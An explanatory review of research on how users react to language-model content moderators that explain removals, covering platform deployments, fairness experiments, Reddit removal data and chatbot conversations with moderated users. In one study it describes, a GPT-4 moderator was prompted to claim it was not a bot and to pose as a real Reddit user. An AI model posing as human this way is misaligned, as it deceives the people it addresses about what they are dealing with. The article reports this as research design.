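# How users react to large language model moderators that explain their decisions

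## What does a language model do when it moderates and explains?

Content moderation means monitoring, screening and removing what people post on an online platform, in line with that platform's rules. A platform can also leave a post up but show it to fewer people. Wisniak (2025) points out in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* that the European Union's Digital Services Act counts this demotion as moderation, along with loss of earnings and account suspension.

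People whose posts are removed usually want to know why, and a removal explanation tells them. The simplest kind is a template explanation, a fixed text sent to everyone who breaks the same rule. Large language models (LLMs), which learn to read and write ordinary language from vast amounts of text, make it practical to send tailored explanations, which are written for one post and refer to its words or context. The same model can also decide whether a post breaks the rules, or discuss the removal with its author afterwards. The term "LLM moderator" covers all of these jobs, but a finding about one may not hold for the others.

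Since 2023, researchers have been asking whether people see a language model's removal of a post as fairer when the model explains it, whether the explanation changes what they post next, and whether they notice when the reason is wrong.

### From a score to a sentence

Most automated moderation does not involve reasons. Classifiers are still the first line of moderation on almost all large social media platforms, according to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026). A classifier learns from old posts that people have labelled and gives each new post a score, such as 0.96 for hate speech. The platform chooses the cut-offs, so software might remove posts that score above 0.95 and send those between 0.6 and 0.95 to a person. These numbers are invented, but platforms do use this scheme. Singh, in *How Meta decides when AI can remove posts*,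 quotes a 2020 explainer in which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said that its systems may remove a post when they are "near-certain" and otherwise put it in line for human review.

The score doesn't include a reason, so any explanation the user receives is a template chosen by category. If the hate-speech score was high, the user gets the hate-speech template. Wisniak adds that most of these systems learn from the labels people gave when applying the policy, inconsistencies included, rather than from the policy's text.

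In August 2026, Indian government officials complained that Meta's automated moderation had removed a department's post about the extradition of "pro-Khalistan" fugitives (Khalistan is a proposed Sikh state) merely because the term appeared in it. Singh reports that Meta says its technology weighs context and does not rely on a fixed list of keywords. A bare score could not settle this dispute, because it would be equally high whether the system had reacted to the word or to something else in the post.

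A language model can work directly from written rules. In the method that Neumann and colleagues examine, called policy-as-prompt, staff write the policy as a plain-language instruction and give it to a general-purpose model along with the post. The model may reply with a single word, or with a label followed by a rule number and a few sentences of reasoning. Ordinary software then extracts the label and acts on it. Staff can change the policy by editing a sentence of the instruction, whereas a classifier would need retraining.

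Whether a model gives a reason for its decision depends on how the developer has set it up. Meta's Llama Guard takes a list of hazards and returns "safe" or "unsafe", so the user learns no more than they would from a classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025 for others to run themselves, takes a developer's written policy and returns a decision and an explanation.

However, the written policy does not fully control the result. Neumann and colleagues describe a "prompt stack", in which instructions from the company that built the model take priority over those of the platform that uses it. A community that believes it is setting hard rules is in practice adding one more instruction to others it did not write. Some volunteer moderators may also keep their prompts secret, for fear that users would find ways round them. Users can then read the community's rules but not the text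 that the model applied.

Models also get cases wrong. *LLM-Mod* (2024) tested a language model's reasoning on 744 posts from nine Reddit communities. The model correctly passed 92.3% of the posts that broke no rule but did poorly at catching those that did. That result is old by the standards of the field. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) describes more recent tests, which Kristina Gligoric of Johns Hopkins University presented in September 2025. In at least 15–20% of cases, models, including the newest commercial ones of the time, failed to tell hateful speech from speech that quotes it in order to object. Prompting the models to write out intermediate steps reduced the error substantially.

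### Three arrangements

A single model can read the post and the policy and produce both a verdict and a reason in one go, as gpt-oss-safeguard does. The reason may come before or after the verdict. A reason generated after the verdict is called a post-hoc explanation.

A model can also explain a decision it did not make. After a volunteer removes a post, or a classifier's score passes the cut-off, the model receives the post, the rules and perhaps the name of the rule at issue, and writes to the author. Wisniak lists instant, personalised messages of this sort among the possible uses of language models, and notes that they might help platforms meet legal duties to give reasons. Every such explanation is post hoc, and if the moderator left no note, the model can only infer a plausible reason from the post.

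Finally, a model can talk with the user afterwards. The user might ask what was wrong with the post, and the model can answer, point to the appeal form or suggest a rewording. Conversational moderation means talking with users about their conduct, either instead of removing content or in addition to it. A help-desk chat about why a post was removed is narrower, since it may never address the user's behavior.

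A message such as "We removed your post because..." can read the same whether the language model made the decision or is explaining someone else's.

### One post, three messages

Suppose that a town has an online forum, and that a member called Dana posts this:

> To the man in the Kestrel Timber jacket who called my mother "vermin" at the bus stop today: she has lived here for forty years. He loads lorries at the Mill Road yard until six, if anyone wants a word with him.

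Two of the forum's rules are relevant to the post. Rule 2 forbids calling people vermin, filth and the like because of where they come from, but lets members quote such language to report or condemn it. Rule 4 forbids details that would let strangers find a private person. The post is borderline because Dana gives no name and "a word" may be only a figure of speech. Suppose, however, that a panel of experienced moderators reads it independently and agrees that the quotation is acceptable but the post should come down under Rule 4 because it gives the workplace and finishing time.

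The forum removes it. Dana might then receive a template:

> We removed your post because it breaks Rule 4 (privacy). Please read the forum rules before you post again.

Or she might receive a tailored explanation that is correct:

> We removed your post because it says where a man works and when he finishes, which would let strangers find him (Rule 4). You may quote what he said to your mother. You can repost it without the last sentence.

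Or she might receive this one:

> We removed your post because it calls a person "vermin". We understand that you were upset on your mother's behalf, and we don't doubt your good intentions. But comparing people to animals does harm whatever the reason, and Rule 2 exists to keep the forum welcoming for families like yours.

This last message is courteous. It quotes the post, cites a real rule and reflects some understanding of what happened at the bus stop. But it is wrong, because Rule 2 has an exception for what Dana did.

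A decision is accurate if it matches the correct application of the rule, as judged by an independent standard. Here the standard is the panel's judgment, so the removal is accurate whichever message goes out. If the post had not included the sentence about the timber yard, removing the post would have been a mistake, but the message about "vermin" would have read just as well and its wording would not have revealed the mistake.

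Persuasiveness is how far an explanation convinces its reader, whether or not it is true. The courteous message may well be more persuasive than the template, which is accurate about the rule but says almost nothing. It may even be more persuasive than the correct tailored message if Dana prefers sympathy to instructions, though it would take a study to confirm either comparison.

Perceived fairness is how fair people say a decision or the process behind it was. A researcher can ask Dana, other members who saw the post disappear, or paid raters who read about the case in a survey. Their answers may differ, in part because Dana, unlike the raters, had a post removed.

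The usual explanation for why messages might change these judgements is procedural justice, the theory that people judge authorities by the quality of the process as well as by the outcome. Its criteria are voice (a chance to put one's side), neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. The courteous message does fairly well on these criteria because it is respectful and offers a motive that a reader could believe, though neither message gives Dana a chance to say anything. But a language model can signal a good process with a few extra words, even if the procedure behind the message was no better than the one behind the template.

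An explanation is faithful if the reason it states is what caused the model's decision, even if that reason is a bad one. Suppose a model decided the case and chose removal because of the word "vermin". The courteous message would then be faithful, because it reports that cause, even though the model misread Rule 2. The explanation about the timber yard would be unfaithful, because it applies the rules correctly but does not report what the model reacted to. Dana cannot tell from reading either text whether it is faithful.

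A wrong reason causes practical problems even when the removal was right. Dana may cut the insult, keep the reference to the timber yard and have the post removed again. Or she may appeal, argue correctly that Rule 2 allows quotation, and find that the post stays down for a reason nobody had told her. Either way, she has less contestability (the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed) than the short template would have given her.

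### Where platforms use language models

Platforms have said a good deal more about using language models to decide than about using them to explain.

In February 2024, according to Wisniak, Meta said it had begun testing language models trained on its Community Standards and was using such models to take posts out of review queues when they were very likely harmless. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of Meta's January 2025 announcements includes the company's statement that language models would now "provide a second opinion on some content before we take enforcement actions". These models therefore contribute to the decision, but Meta did not promise in that statement to show users the second opinion.

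The Guardian's *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI* (10 August 2025) reported that TikTok would dismiss its 150 Berlin moderators and pass their work to AI and contractors. Plans to cut hundreds of jobs in Britain emerged the same month. Neowin's *TikTok letting go of hundreds of UK moderators for AI systems* reported that the company cited advances in technologies such as large language models. We can't tell from these staffing plans how many decisions a language model now makes, or what the affected users read.

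On 19 March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that "more advanced AI systems" would take on much more enforcement over the next few years and outside contractors would do less. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. The announcement did not call these systems language models, but Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) did so the same day. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises a Financial Times report that language models had replaced roughly half of Meta's human moderation requests by June, and that the company planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

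Meta says that in its own tests the models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more real violations. One insider told the Financial Times that the models still remove harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout. The newspaper also reported that the models learn from reviewers' past decisions, so they still depend on human labels.

Reddit's Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post or comment breaks the intent of a community's rule, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). The older tool, Automod, looks mainly for words and patterns. Reddit lets its volunteer moderators choose whether a suspected breach is sent to a queue, filtered or removed automatically. When the article appeared on 5 August 2026, Reddit had tested Rules Hub in over 700 communities and was opening it to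 all new ones. Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026) records that in September Reddit extended access to communities with no Automod set-up and to moderators who had recently joined its early access programme.

There is much less public information about explanations. Rules Hub logs why it acted, but the logs are for moderators to inspect, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). On 8 October 2026, Reddit announced a small test of automatic notices to authors whose posts a moderator had removed by hand without adding a reason. Reddit said the notices "won't provide a removal reason".

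Meta comes closest to the third arrangement, the conversation afterwards. Its AI support assistant, which began rolling out worldwide in March 2026, is meant to help people see why their content was removed and find and track an appeal. Meta's *Customer support* page shows a chat window with an explanation of a removal and a button for requesting review. Only the user can start such a chat. Meta does not say whether the assistant writes the explanation for the specific post or retrieves stored text about the rule.

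The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has had early and confidential access to the company's LLM-based enforcement system. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (1 October 2026) still lists better explanations to users among the potential benefits, and the Board is asking the public how platforms should make such enforcement transparent to the people it affects. Evidence of how users react to model-written reasons comes mainly from experiments.

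## Do explanations make removals seem fairer, and does it matter who gives them?

Moderators were explaining removals long before language models could. On Reddit, volunteers run communities called subreddits, where they set the rules, remove posts and choose whether to say why. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) reported that Reddit itself did not notify users of removals and most communities didn't either, so users might find out only when they looked for their post and it wasn't there. Moderators who did give a reason either wrote to the user themselves or set up a tool such as AutoModerator to do it.

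The researchers surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after each had a post removed. Only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, 37% did not understand why it had happened, and 29% expressed some frustration. One participant, who had been hoping for advice, felt sad that "my effort in making that post was for nothing". People who had read the community's rules or received an explanation were more likely to see the removal as fair and to say they would post again.

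This evidence is encouraging, and it comes from people who had been moderated themselves. But a survey of this kind can't show that the explanations caused the better opinions. Moderators who explain removals may run their communities better in other ways, or they may explain clear cases more often than doubtful ones. Jhaver and colleagues also did not check whether the removals were correct, because they felt outsiders who did not know a community's norms could not judge. Some people may therefore have called their removal fair because the decision was right.

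A second study from 2019, by Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, looked at what Reddit users did after a removal. According to *Common sense or censorship* (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021), it found no difference in later posting between users who received their explanation from an algorithm and those who received it from a volunteer.

### A reason, a link or nothing

In April 2020, Gonçalves and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal, who matched their country's internet users in age, gender, education and ethnicity. Each person saw a post containing either swearing or hate speech, and then a notice that a moderator had removed it for breaking the rules. Participants read that the moderator was either a member of the platform's staff (John, Joost or Pedro, depending on the country) or an algorithm named ModerHate. Some notices gave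 no further information, some added a working link to the community guidelines, and some gave the specific reason, either profanity or hate speech.

People found the moderation more transparent when the notice gave a specific reason, but they rated neither the outcome nor the process as measurably fairer. The researchers had predicted, in a plan they registered beforehand, that the reason would make the removal seem fairer.

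When the moderator was an algorithm, linking to the guidelines did worse than giving no explanation. It lowered the perceived fairness of the outcome by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale and trust in the moderator by 0.26. When the moderator was human, the estimated effect on fairness was very close to zero. The drop is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, but it matters because pointing people to the guidelines is so common. Perhaps a bare link from a machine seems dismissive, though the experiment did not test this. Dana's template, which named a rule and told her to read the rest, falls somewhere between the link and the specific reason.

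Explanations were associated with perceived fairness on Reddit but not in this experiment. One likely reason is that the experiment's participants already knew what was wrong with the post. They could see it, and the researchers had chosen it from ten candidates because earlier participants found it plainly hateful or plainly profane, so the label "hate speech" added very little. On Reddit, more than a third of the people surveyed had no idea what they had done wrong, so they could learn something from an explanation. The participants in the experiment were also onlookers, who had nothing to lose by accepting that a stranger's post should be removed.

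The type of post and participants' agreement with it both influenced the fairness ratings more than the explanation did. In the main model, participants rated the removal of hate speech 0.92 points fairer than the removal of profanity. Each extra point of agreement with the post, again on a seven-point scale, lowered the perceived fairness of the outcome by 0.13 points. That amounts to a 0.78-point difference between someone who completely rejected the post and someone who completely endorsed it, nearly three times the reduction caused by the link.

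Agreement with the post lowered ratings of the process too, by 0.10 per point, although people on both sides had read about the same process. This makes it harder to use fairness ratings to judge explanations, because a message can score well merely because its readers wanted the post gone. Gonçalves and colleagues controlled for agreement, and random assignment should also spread sympathetic readers evenly across the groups, which a survey of real removals can't do.

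### Human or algorithm?

The same experiment found no difference between the human and the algorithm in fairness, legitimacy or trust. The one clear difference was in transparency, and it went against the researchers' prediction. With no reason given, participants rated the algorithm 4.90 for transparency and the human 4.66. With a specific reason, the ratings rose to 5.26 and 5.33, so the explanation improved the human moderator's rating more and left the two nearly equal.

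In *Content Moderation on Social Media*, Wang and Kim (2023) had 478 participants judge removals of hate speech by an AI system, a human, or both together, with or without an explanation. Participants' trust in the decision and willingness to accept it were about the same whoever had moderated. When there was an explanation, however, they trusted a joint decision by human and AI more than a decision by a human alone, and this made them more willing to accept it. This effect appeared only when the hate speech targeted Muslims, not when it targeted gay people. Because the study compared several combinations of moderator, explanation and target, a benefit found for only one target needs to be replicated before a platform relies on it.

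*When AI moderates online content* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) also found that people trusted AI moderators as much as human ones. The study's 676 participants saw content that a moderator had or had not flagged as hate speech or suicidal thoughts.

On this evidence, labelling a moderator as AI does not by itself make people trust it less. However, the algorithm in Gonçalves and colleagues' experiment was always right. Earlier research cited in their paper found that people punished algorithms more heavily than humans for mistakes, so the result might not hold after a wrong removal. ModerHate was also only a name on a notice. All three teams published before Meta announced its tests of language models, and their results concern people's ideas about AI more than anything a language model wrote.

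### What Reddit users did next

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, returned to Reddit with far more data: 11.8 million removal explanations that moderators posted as public comments between January 2021 and December 2025, addressed to 9.3 million users in about 61,000 communities. They compared how much those users posted before and after receiving an explanation, and looked at how often they got into trouble again. Because every removal in the data came with an explanation, the study can compare different kinds of explanation but can't show whether explaining a removal is better than not explaining it.

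The researchers sorted the senders by username. They counted an account as a bot if its name contained "bot" or "auto", and as a shared team account if it contained "modteam". They presumed that the remaining accounts, which they call personal, belonged to individual people.

Nobody asked the users how they felt, so Zhou and colleagues inferred reactions from behaviour. They defined self-censorship as a sharp and sustained fall in posting. For each user they calculated

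x = ln(posts after ÷ (posts before + 1)),

where the added 1 stands for the removed post, and turned the result into a score between 0 and 1:

self-censorship = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.443(x + 1.846))).

The score passes 0.5 when a user's posting drops by more than about 84%, a steeper fall than 95% of Reddit users have in an ordinary month. For example, a user with nine earlier posts plus the removed one scores 0.07 if she posts ten times in the following period, 0.16 if she posts five times, and 0.66 if she posts only once.

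Resistance means that moderators keep removing the person's posts. The score stays near zero for most people and rises steeply once about half of what they post leads to another removal. Compliance is calculated as (1 − self-censorship) × (1 − resistance). A "compliant" user is therefore anyone who keeps posting and has few posts removed, including people who learned the rule, people who learned to get round the filter, and people whose later violations nobody noticed. Zhou and colleagues raise this problem when they discuss the earlier finding that explanations can keep people posting.

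Users complied most and self-censored least when they heard from a bot. On the 0-to-1 scale, their compliance scores were 0.078 higher than those of users who heard from a team account and 0.045 higher than those of users who heard from a personal account. Their self-censorship scores were 0.085 and 0.072 lower, respectively. Differences in resistance were statistically significant but too small to matter much, because the typical user in every group had no further removals.

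The authors call this an "impersonality advantage". In their view, users take a bot's message as the routine application of a rule, whereas a message from a person feels like a judgement on them. Team accounts do worst because they are neither clearly human nor clearly automated, and an appeal to one seems hopeless. This may be right, but the study did not measure any of these feelings, and the bots also had a much easier job:

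| Sender | Explanations | Share about account issues | Share about harmful or illegal content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 10,163,786 | 55% | 0.5% |
| Team accounts | 557,065 | 18% | 7.0% |
| Personal accounts | 1,074,185 | 15% | 3.8% |

(The percentages are calculated from the counts that Zhou and colleagues give.)

"Account issues" means that the account was too new, was unverified or had too little karma, Reddit's score of the votes a user has received. The post itself may be fine, so a newcomer has little reason to feel insulted, and he can often fix the problem by waiting. If he then posts again, he counts as compliant. The share of messages that dealt with harmful or illegal content was about fourteen times as high for team accounts as for bots, and harmful content had the highest self-censorship and the lowest compliance of any category.

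The mix of categories can't fully explain the bots' advantage, which also appeared within each category. It was modest for formatting mistakes and much larger for harmful content. But cases within a category can also differ. A bot that works from a list of words will catch blatant slurs and leave less obvious threats to the volunteers. The users whose posts the volunteers remove may be angrier or more committed before they receive any message.

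The self-censorship score is also undefined for users who never post again, because the formula takes a logarithm and zero has none. The results therefore depend on how the researchers treated these users, who withdrew most completely. Many of them are probably newcomers whose first post a bot rejected.

For these reasons, the study is better evidence of what happens after different messages than of what the messages cause. Zhou and colleagues say that their observational design does not allow causal conclusions and that usernames are an imperfect way to identify bots.

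It also isn't evidence about language models. A script that sends everyone the same paragraph and a language model that writes a new one each time would both count as bots if their usernames matched the criteria. The username also identifies only the sender of the explanation, and a volunteer may have made the decision. The data stop in December 2025, months before Reddit opened its Rules Hub to all new communities.

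### Wording that went with more trouble

The study's analysis of wording is the part most relevant to language models. Zhou and colleagues used software to count words of different types, combined the counts into broader dimensions such as length or warmth, and checked which dimensions were associated with which later behaviour.

Across all cases, messages that gave causes ("because" explanations), used positive framing, or had a warm tone were associated with less resistance. Longer and more elaborate messages, and those that cited numbers about the community, were associated with more resistance. Users who received friendly direct address were less likely to withdraw but more likely to have further posts removed.

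Some of these patterns were much stronger for harmful or illegal content. The link between length and resistance was nearly five times as steep as for account issues. Citing community numbers had the strongest link with resistance of anything in the model, and the link for direct address more than doubled. Emphatic, prosocial messages were instead linked to less resistance, and the drop was much larger for harmful content than for account issues. Reasoned, step-by-step wording went with less resistance when the problem was formatting but more when it was the account itself, perhaps because users can correct a title but can't change their account's age.

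The authors call the result for long messages an "irony of effort" and suggest that a lengthy justification signals how serious the matter is and provokes the user. But the causation could easily run the other way, because moderators have good reason to write at length to known troublemakers, who will probably offend again whatever the message says. The evidence for serious cases is also thinner than the total of 11.8 million explanations suggests. Only about 131,000 of them concerned harmful or illegal content, and of the 480 combinations of wording and context that the team tested, 33 remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

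This is a reason for platforms to test messages of different lengths before assuming that more explanation is better, but it isn't enough on its own for me to recommend shorter ones.

A language model can easily produce long, personal messages. The courteous note to Dana is a typical example, several times as long as the template and addressed directly to her throughout.

### The model as judge and as explainer

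The main evidence on reactions to language models themselves is a study led by Matthew Katsaros, who directs the Social Media Governance Initiative at Yale Law School's Justice Collaboratory. He was already hopeful about automation. In *Online Content Moderation*, Katsaros, Kim and Tyler (2023) had asked whether procedural justice could guide moderation online. They argued that platforms could build the preconditions for procedural justice into algorithmic decisions, provided the platforms understood what people like and dislike about algorithms.

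Katsaros presented the newer work in September 2025. Bernard reports that he began by describing a "trust deficit": studies since 2022 had broadly found that people trust automated moderation less than human moderation. The automated moderators in those studies were not necessarily language models. His summary is more negative than the experiments by Gonçalves, Wang and Molina and their co-authors suggest, so the answer depends heavily on which studies one counts.

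His team then studied two uses of language models. In one, the model made the moderation decision, and participants rated it below a human moderator on procedural justice. In the other, participants played users whose posts had been removed and who could turn to a range of AI agents built on language models, and they reacted favourably. The researchers concluded that language models can build trust when they explain decisions and help users understand a platform's policy, but not when they act as the moderator.

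Procedural justice could explain the contrast. When a model decides, it has power over users, who may doubt that it understood the post or cares about getting the decision right. A model that only explains the decision lacks that power and may seem to be on the user's side. Being able to talk to it also gives users something like a chance to be heard, though less of one than an appeal if the chat can't change the decision.

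But the evidence is slight. The programme of the Trust & Safety Research Conference (2025) lists the presentation as a seven-minute lightning talk, and the team does not appear to have published a paper. Bernard's summary gives no sample size or effect sizes, so we can't tell how strongly participants preferred human moderators. It also doesn't mention whether the team controlled for agreement with the removal. Participants were also role-playing, and people may be more patient with a helpful machine when the post they have lost is imaginary.

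It is also unclear from the summary what the explaining agents were compared with. If the alternative was no help, the result may show only that people like help, and a human explainer might have done as well or better. A test of the language model's particular contribution would have a model explain a decision to some users and a person explain the same decision to others. Who made the decision would matter too, since people may welcome a model that explains a human moderator's ruling but be much less receptive to one that explains its own.

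Other research on model-written explanations has mostly measured their quality. For example, *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025) had evaluators rate explanations by three language models, with 45 samples from each of five countries. They scored the explanations for fluency and helpfulness and said which they preferred, and most favoured a model called Aya-23. However, the study aimed to help moderators, and the evaluators were not people whose posts had been removed. Those people may still feel badly treated when an explanation is fluent and helpful.

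There is also commercial interest in using language models to explain moderation. At the same conference, Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, suggested that language models could explain policies and moderation actions to users. Willner co-founded a company that sells language-model moderation to platforms. According to Bernard, he also said that the best point at which to intervene with users was still an open question.

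Katsaros's participants rated the automated moderator lower, while Reddit users behaved best after hearing from bots. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Katsaros measured what people thought of the moderator, while Zhou and colleagues measured whether they kept posting and avoided further removals. A person can resent a machine's authority and still fix the title of a post. The bots on Reddit were also mostly enforcing simple requirements, such as account age, that need little interpretation. Deciding whether Dana's post is an insult or a report of one requires a language model to make a kind of judgement that isn't needed to check a user's karma.

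## How do moderated users respond when a language model talks with them?

After a removal notice gives the user a reason, the exchange usually ends. Conversational moderation lets the user reply, which should help if procedural justice theory is correct that having a voice matters. Human moderators seldom do it, partly because talking with hostile people is slow and draining, so researchers have asked whether a language model could do it instead.

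Two teams have tested conversations between language models and moderated users in some depth. One paid people to play the part of moderated users, and the other approached Reddit users who had recently had a comment removed. In both studies, the language model talked with users but had no role in deciding what to remove.

### Playing a moderated user

*Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?* (Cho, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 20 heated conversations from large Reddit communities about news, technology and science. The researchers recruited 28 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to continue the conversations as the user whose comment the moderator had picked out. The moderator wrote first, and each side took three turns. The researchers told participants that the moderator might be a bot or a person, though it was always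 a bot.

Afterwards the participants answered four questions on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). They rated how specific the moderator's feedback was, how fair it was, and whether the moderator had made them more cooperative and more respectful.

There were five moderators. Two used Cosmo-XL, a dialogue model that its developers had trained to encourage considerate behaviour, and one of these also received rules of thumb from a second model called Canary. The other three were GPT-4 with different instructions:

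- The plain version simply had to moderate the conversation and make it more civil.
- The nonviolent version had to act as "a wise and loving being" and use nonviolent communication, a method for building empathy between people in conflict.
- The Socratic version had to acknowledge people's frustrations, put a counterargument to each of them, and suggest specific ways to make their point better. Its prompt also told it that it was not a bot and should write like a real Reddit user.

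The team then showed each finished conversation to four other participants, who answered the same questions as observers. The averages below are from the version of Cho and colleagues' paper published in 2024. The role-players' score is first and the observers' is second.

| Moderator | Specific | Fair | More cooperative | More respectful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmo-XL | 0.84 / 1.25 | 0.61 / 0.98 | 0.82 / 1.09 | 0.87 / 1.13 |
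| Cosmo-XL with Canary | 0.70 / 1.24 | 0.72 / 1.07 | 0.92 / 1.23 | 0.85 / 1.10 |
| GPT-4, plain | 2.58 / 2.63 | 2.86 / 2.71 | 2.36 / 1.73 | 2.22 / 1.66 |
| GPT-4, nonviolent | 2.34 / 2.85 | 2.79 / 2.74 | 2.13 / 1.55 | 1.66 / 1.37 |
| GPT-4, Socratic | 3.24 / 3.48 | 3.30 / 3.14 | 2.62 / 1.89 | 2.46 / 1.78 |

The samples are small, with 36 to 40 role-played conversations for each moderator. The Socratic version did best on every measure, but its lead over all the others was statistically significant only for specificity and fairness. The team also refined its prompt the most, so its success may owe as much to that extra work as to the Socratic method.

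Role-players rated the Socratic moderator's fairness between "somewhat" and "very", but rated its effect on their own respectfulness lower, about halfway between "so-so" and "somewhat".

This gap is not very surprising, because a model can score highly on specificity just by following its prompt to make "specific, not generic" suggestions, whereas becoming more respectful is up to the user. The more participants liked or agreed with the character they were playing, the more they said the moderator had made them more cooperative and respectful (correlations of 0.27 to 0.37). These feelings were almost unrelated to their ratings of specificity and fairness. Cho and colleagues had instead expected participants who sympathised with the character to resist changing their behaviour.

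In one sample conversation about China's social credit system, the character complains that Westerners judge other cultures by their own standards. The Socratic moderator encouraged him to consider other viewpoints. The participant replied that the West should not think every country with unusual laws is evil, which roughly repeated the character's original complaint. The advice was reasonable, but it was about how to discuss the topic better, and the character wanted to win the argument. When the nonviolent moderator asked everyone to avoid being condescending, the participant answered that Americans are always condescending.

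Participants were also told to capture their character's attitudes and emotions, and not to be afraid to be obscene if the character was, so someone who played a rude user well would have stayed rude.

### What the observers saw

Observers roughly agreed with the role-players about whether GPT-4's feedback was specific and fair, but they saw less change in the user. They scored cooperation and respect 0.29 to 0.73 points lower than the role-players did, and the difference was statistically significant for all three GPT-4 moderators.

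Cho and colleagues conclude that observers' ratings can't accurately reflect how effective a moderator is, because a user's replies don't show everything he has felt. That could be true, but the role-players could also have overrated their own improvement, having just spent several turns with a patient moderator in a paid study about moderation. The observers judged what the user wrote, which is all that other members of a forum would see. I would put more weight on their scores if the question is whether the community gets a more civil discussion. Neither the observers' scores nor the role-players' can show what a user would do the following week.

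The researchers also had GPT-4 fill in the survey as a possible cheap substitute for human raters. Its answers correlated fairly well with people's, but it rated the Cosmo-XL moderators too highly and could not reliably rank moderators with similar ratings.

The larger worry is that participants were role-playing. Cho and colleagues defend this by citing the Stanford prison experiment and Milgram's obedience studies, which suggest that people can get absorbed in a role even in an artificial situation. Some of Cho's participants did find theirs emotionally taxing. But they were paid $1.50 to defend a stranger's comment, so they lost nothing when a moderator criticised it. To learn how people react when the comment is their own, researchers had to ask them.

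### Asking people who had lost a comment

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had a language model talk with moderated users on Reddit between August 2023 and April 2024. They contacted the moderators of 58 communities, and seven communities agreed to take part. These ranged in size from r/unitedstatesofindia, with 464,000 members, to r/aww, with 37 million.

Users were eligible if moderators or automatic moderation tools had removed one of their comments and Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, had scored that comment as toxic. The cut-off was 0.7 for comments that moderators had removed and 0.85 for those that tools had removed. Requiring both signals should exclude many false alarms, but nobody checked the removals against an independent standard. Most of the examples in the paper are plainly abusive, but one calls politicians stupid and argues that opportunities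 should depend on merit. The user who wrote it might reasonably have wondered what they had done wrong.

The researchers sent 7,393 invitations through the channel that moderators use to write to members. The invitations came openly from a research bot and offered no payment. 893 people (12%) agreed, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot or a control group. People in the control group had been told that the bot would message them if they were chosen, and they heard nothing more.

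Because people were randomly assigned after they had agreed to take part, the two groups should be equally willing to talk, and a later difference between them would be an effect of the chatbot. However, the results apply only to the kind of person who accepts such an invitation. The control group also received some of the treatment, since everyone in it got a message about their online behavior. The message linked to Purdue University's *Chatbot study consent*, which gave a study title containing the words "to Reduce Toxicity in Online Communities". If being approached this way makes people more careful, comparing the groups won't show it.

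### From "why did you write that?" to a broader question

The first wave ran until December 2023. The bot opened by quoting the removed comment and asking the user why he thought he had written it. What it did next depended on the group:

- In the default condition (106 people) it tried to help the user understand why the comment was inappropriate.
- In the narrative condition (98) it also told stories about the harm toxic comments do and the benefits of changing.
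- In the norms condition (101) it had the community's rules in its prompt and explained how the comment went against them.

Another 91 people were in the control group. All three prompts asked the model to be kind and empathetic.

In many of these conversations, users became defensive, the discussion stayed stuck on the one comment, and people found the bots condescending. Foote and colleagues therefore changed several things at once for the second wave. The invitation no longer mentioned a removed comment and only asked whether the user would talk about how they interacted on Reddit. The researchers prompted the model to be casual, avoid being judgemental and leave specific comments alone. The first question was now either what makes an online conversation productive (135 people) or whether the user had ever behaved online in a way they weren't proud of (113). The control group had 249 people.

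Fewer people agreed to talk with the new version, but the conversations were less often hostile and more often included self-reflection. About 20% of the people invited in the first wave agreed to take part, compared with 9% in the second, which used the new version. The researchers labelled 29% of conversations in the first wave as hostile and 11% in the second, while the share with some self-reflection rose from about 12% to 34%. The percentages for hostility and self-reflection leave out people who agreed but never answered the bot's opening question.

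It is tempting to credit the gentler bot for all of this, but the softer invitation may also have attracted different people. A rough calculation from the paper's figures, assuming that everyone who agreed had been given a chatbot, makes the point:

| Per 100 people invited | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Agree to take part | 20 | 9 |
| Have a conversation with self-reflection | 2.1 | 2.3 |
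| Have a hostile conversation | 5.1 | 0.8 |

The redesign mostly got rid of hostile and superficial conversations, and hardly changed the number of reflective ones per hundred invitations. This would fit with people likely to be angry no longer accepting, but a better bot combined with a less eye-catching invitation could also produce the same numbers. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two waves.

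A gentler approach is still useful to a platform that wants to avoid provoking people. But most users don't take part, and those who ignore the invitation to talk may be the ones moderators most want to reach.

### What irritated people

The conversations were mostly short, with a median of three messages from each side over about 21 minutes. Some went surprisingly well. One man said he had insulted somebody because that person was stupid, then enthusiastically accepted the bot's offer to suggest better ways of expressing himself. Another user first defended her comment but later agreed that she had said something she "shouldn't have". Others asked for advice and thanked the bot for it.

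The most common complaint, particularly in the first wave, was condescension. One user asked whether the bot's purpose was "to piss me off". Another called a long suggestion about behaving more civilly "silly and unnecessary". Quoting the community's norms or telling stories with a moral could lead users to reflect, but often made them feel talked down to. Similarly, longer explanations in Reddit's removal messages were associated with more trouble afterwards. The order of events is clearer here because users complained in reply to the bot's message.

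Users also said that the bot didn't understand what had happened. One protested that he had been agreeing with the person he was talking to, and that his rude word referred to a company's chief executive. He may well have been right. The model's prompts included the removed comment and the chat so far, but not the thread in which the comment had appeared, so the model could not determine whether an insult was aimed at another member, a public figure or nobody.

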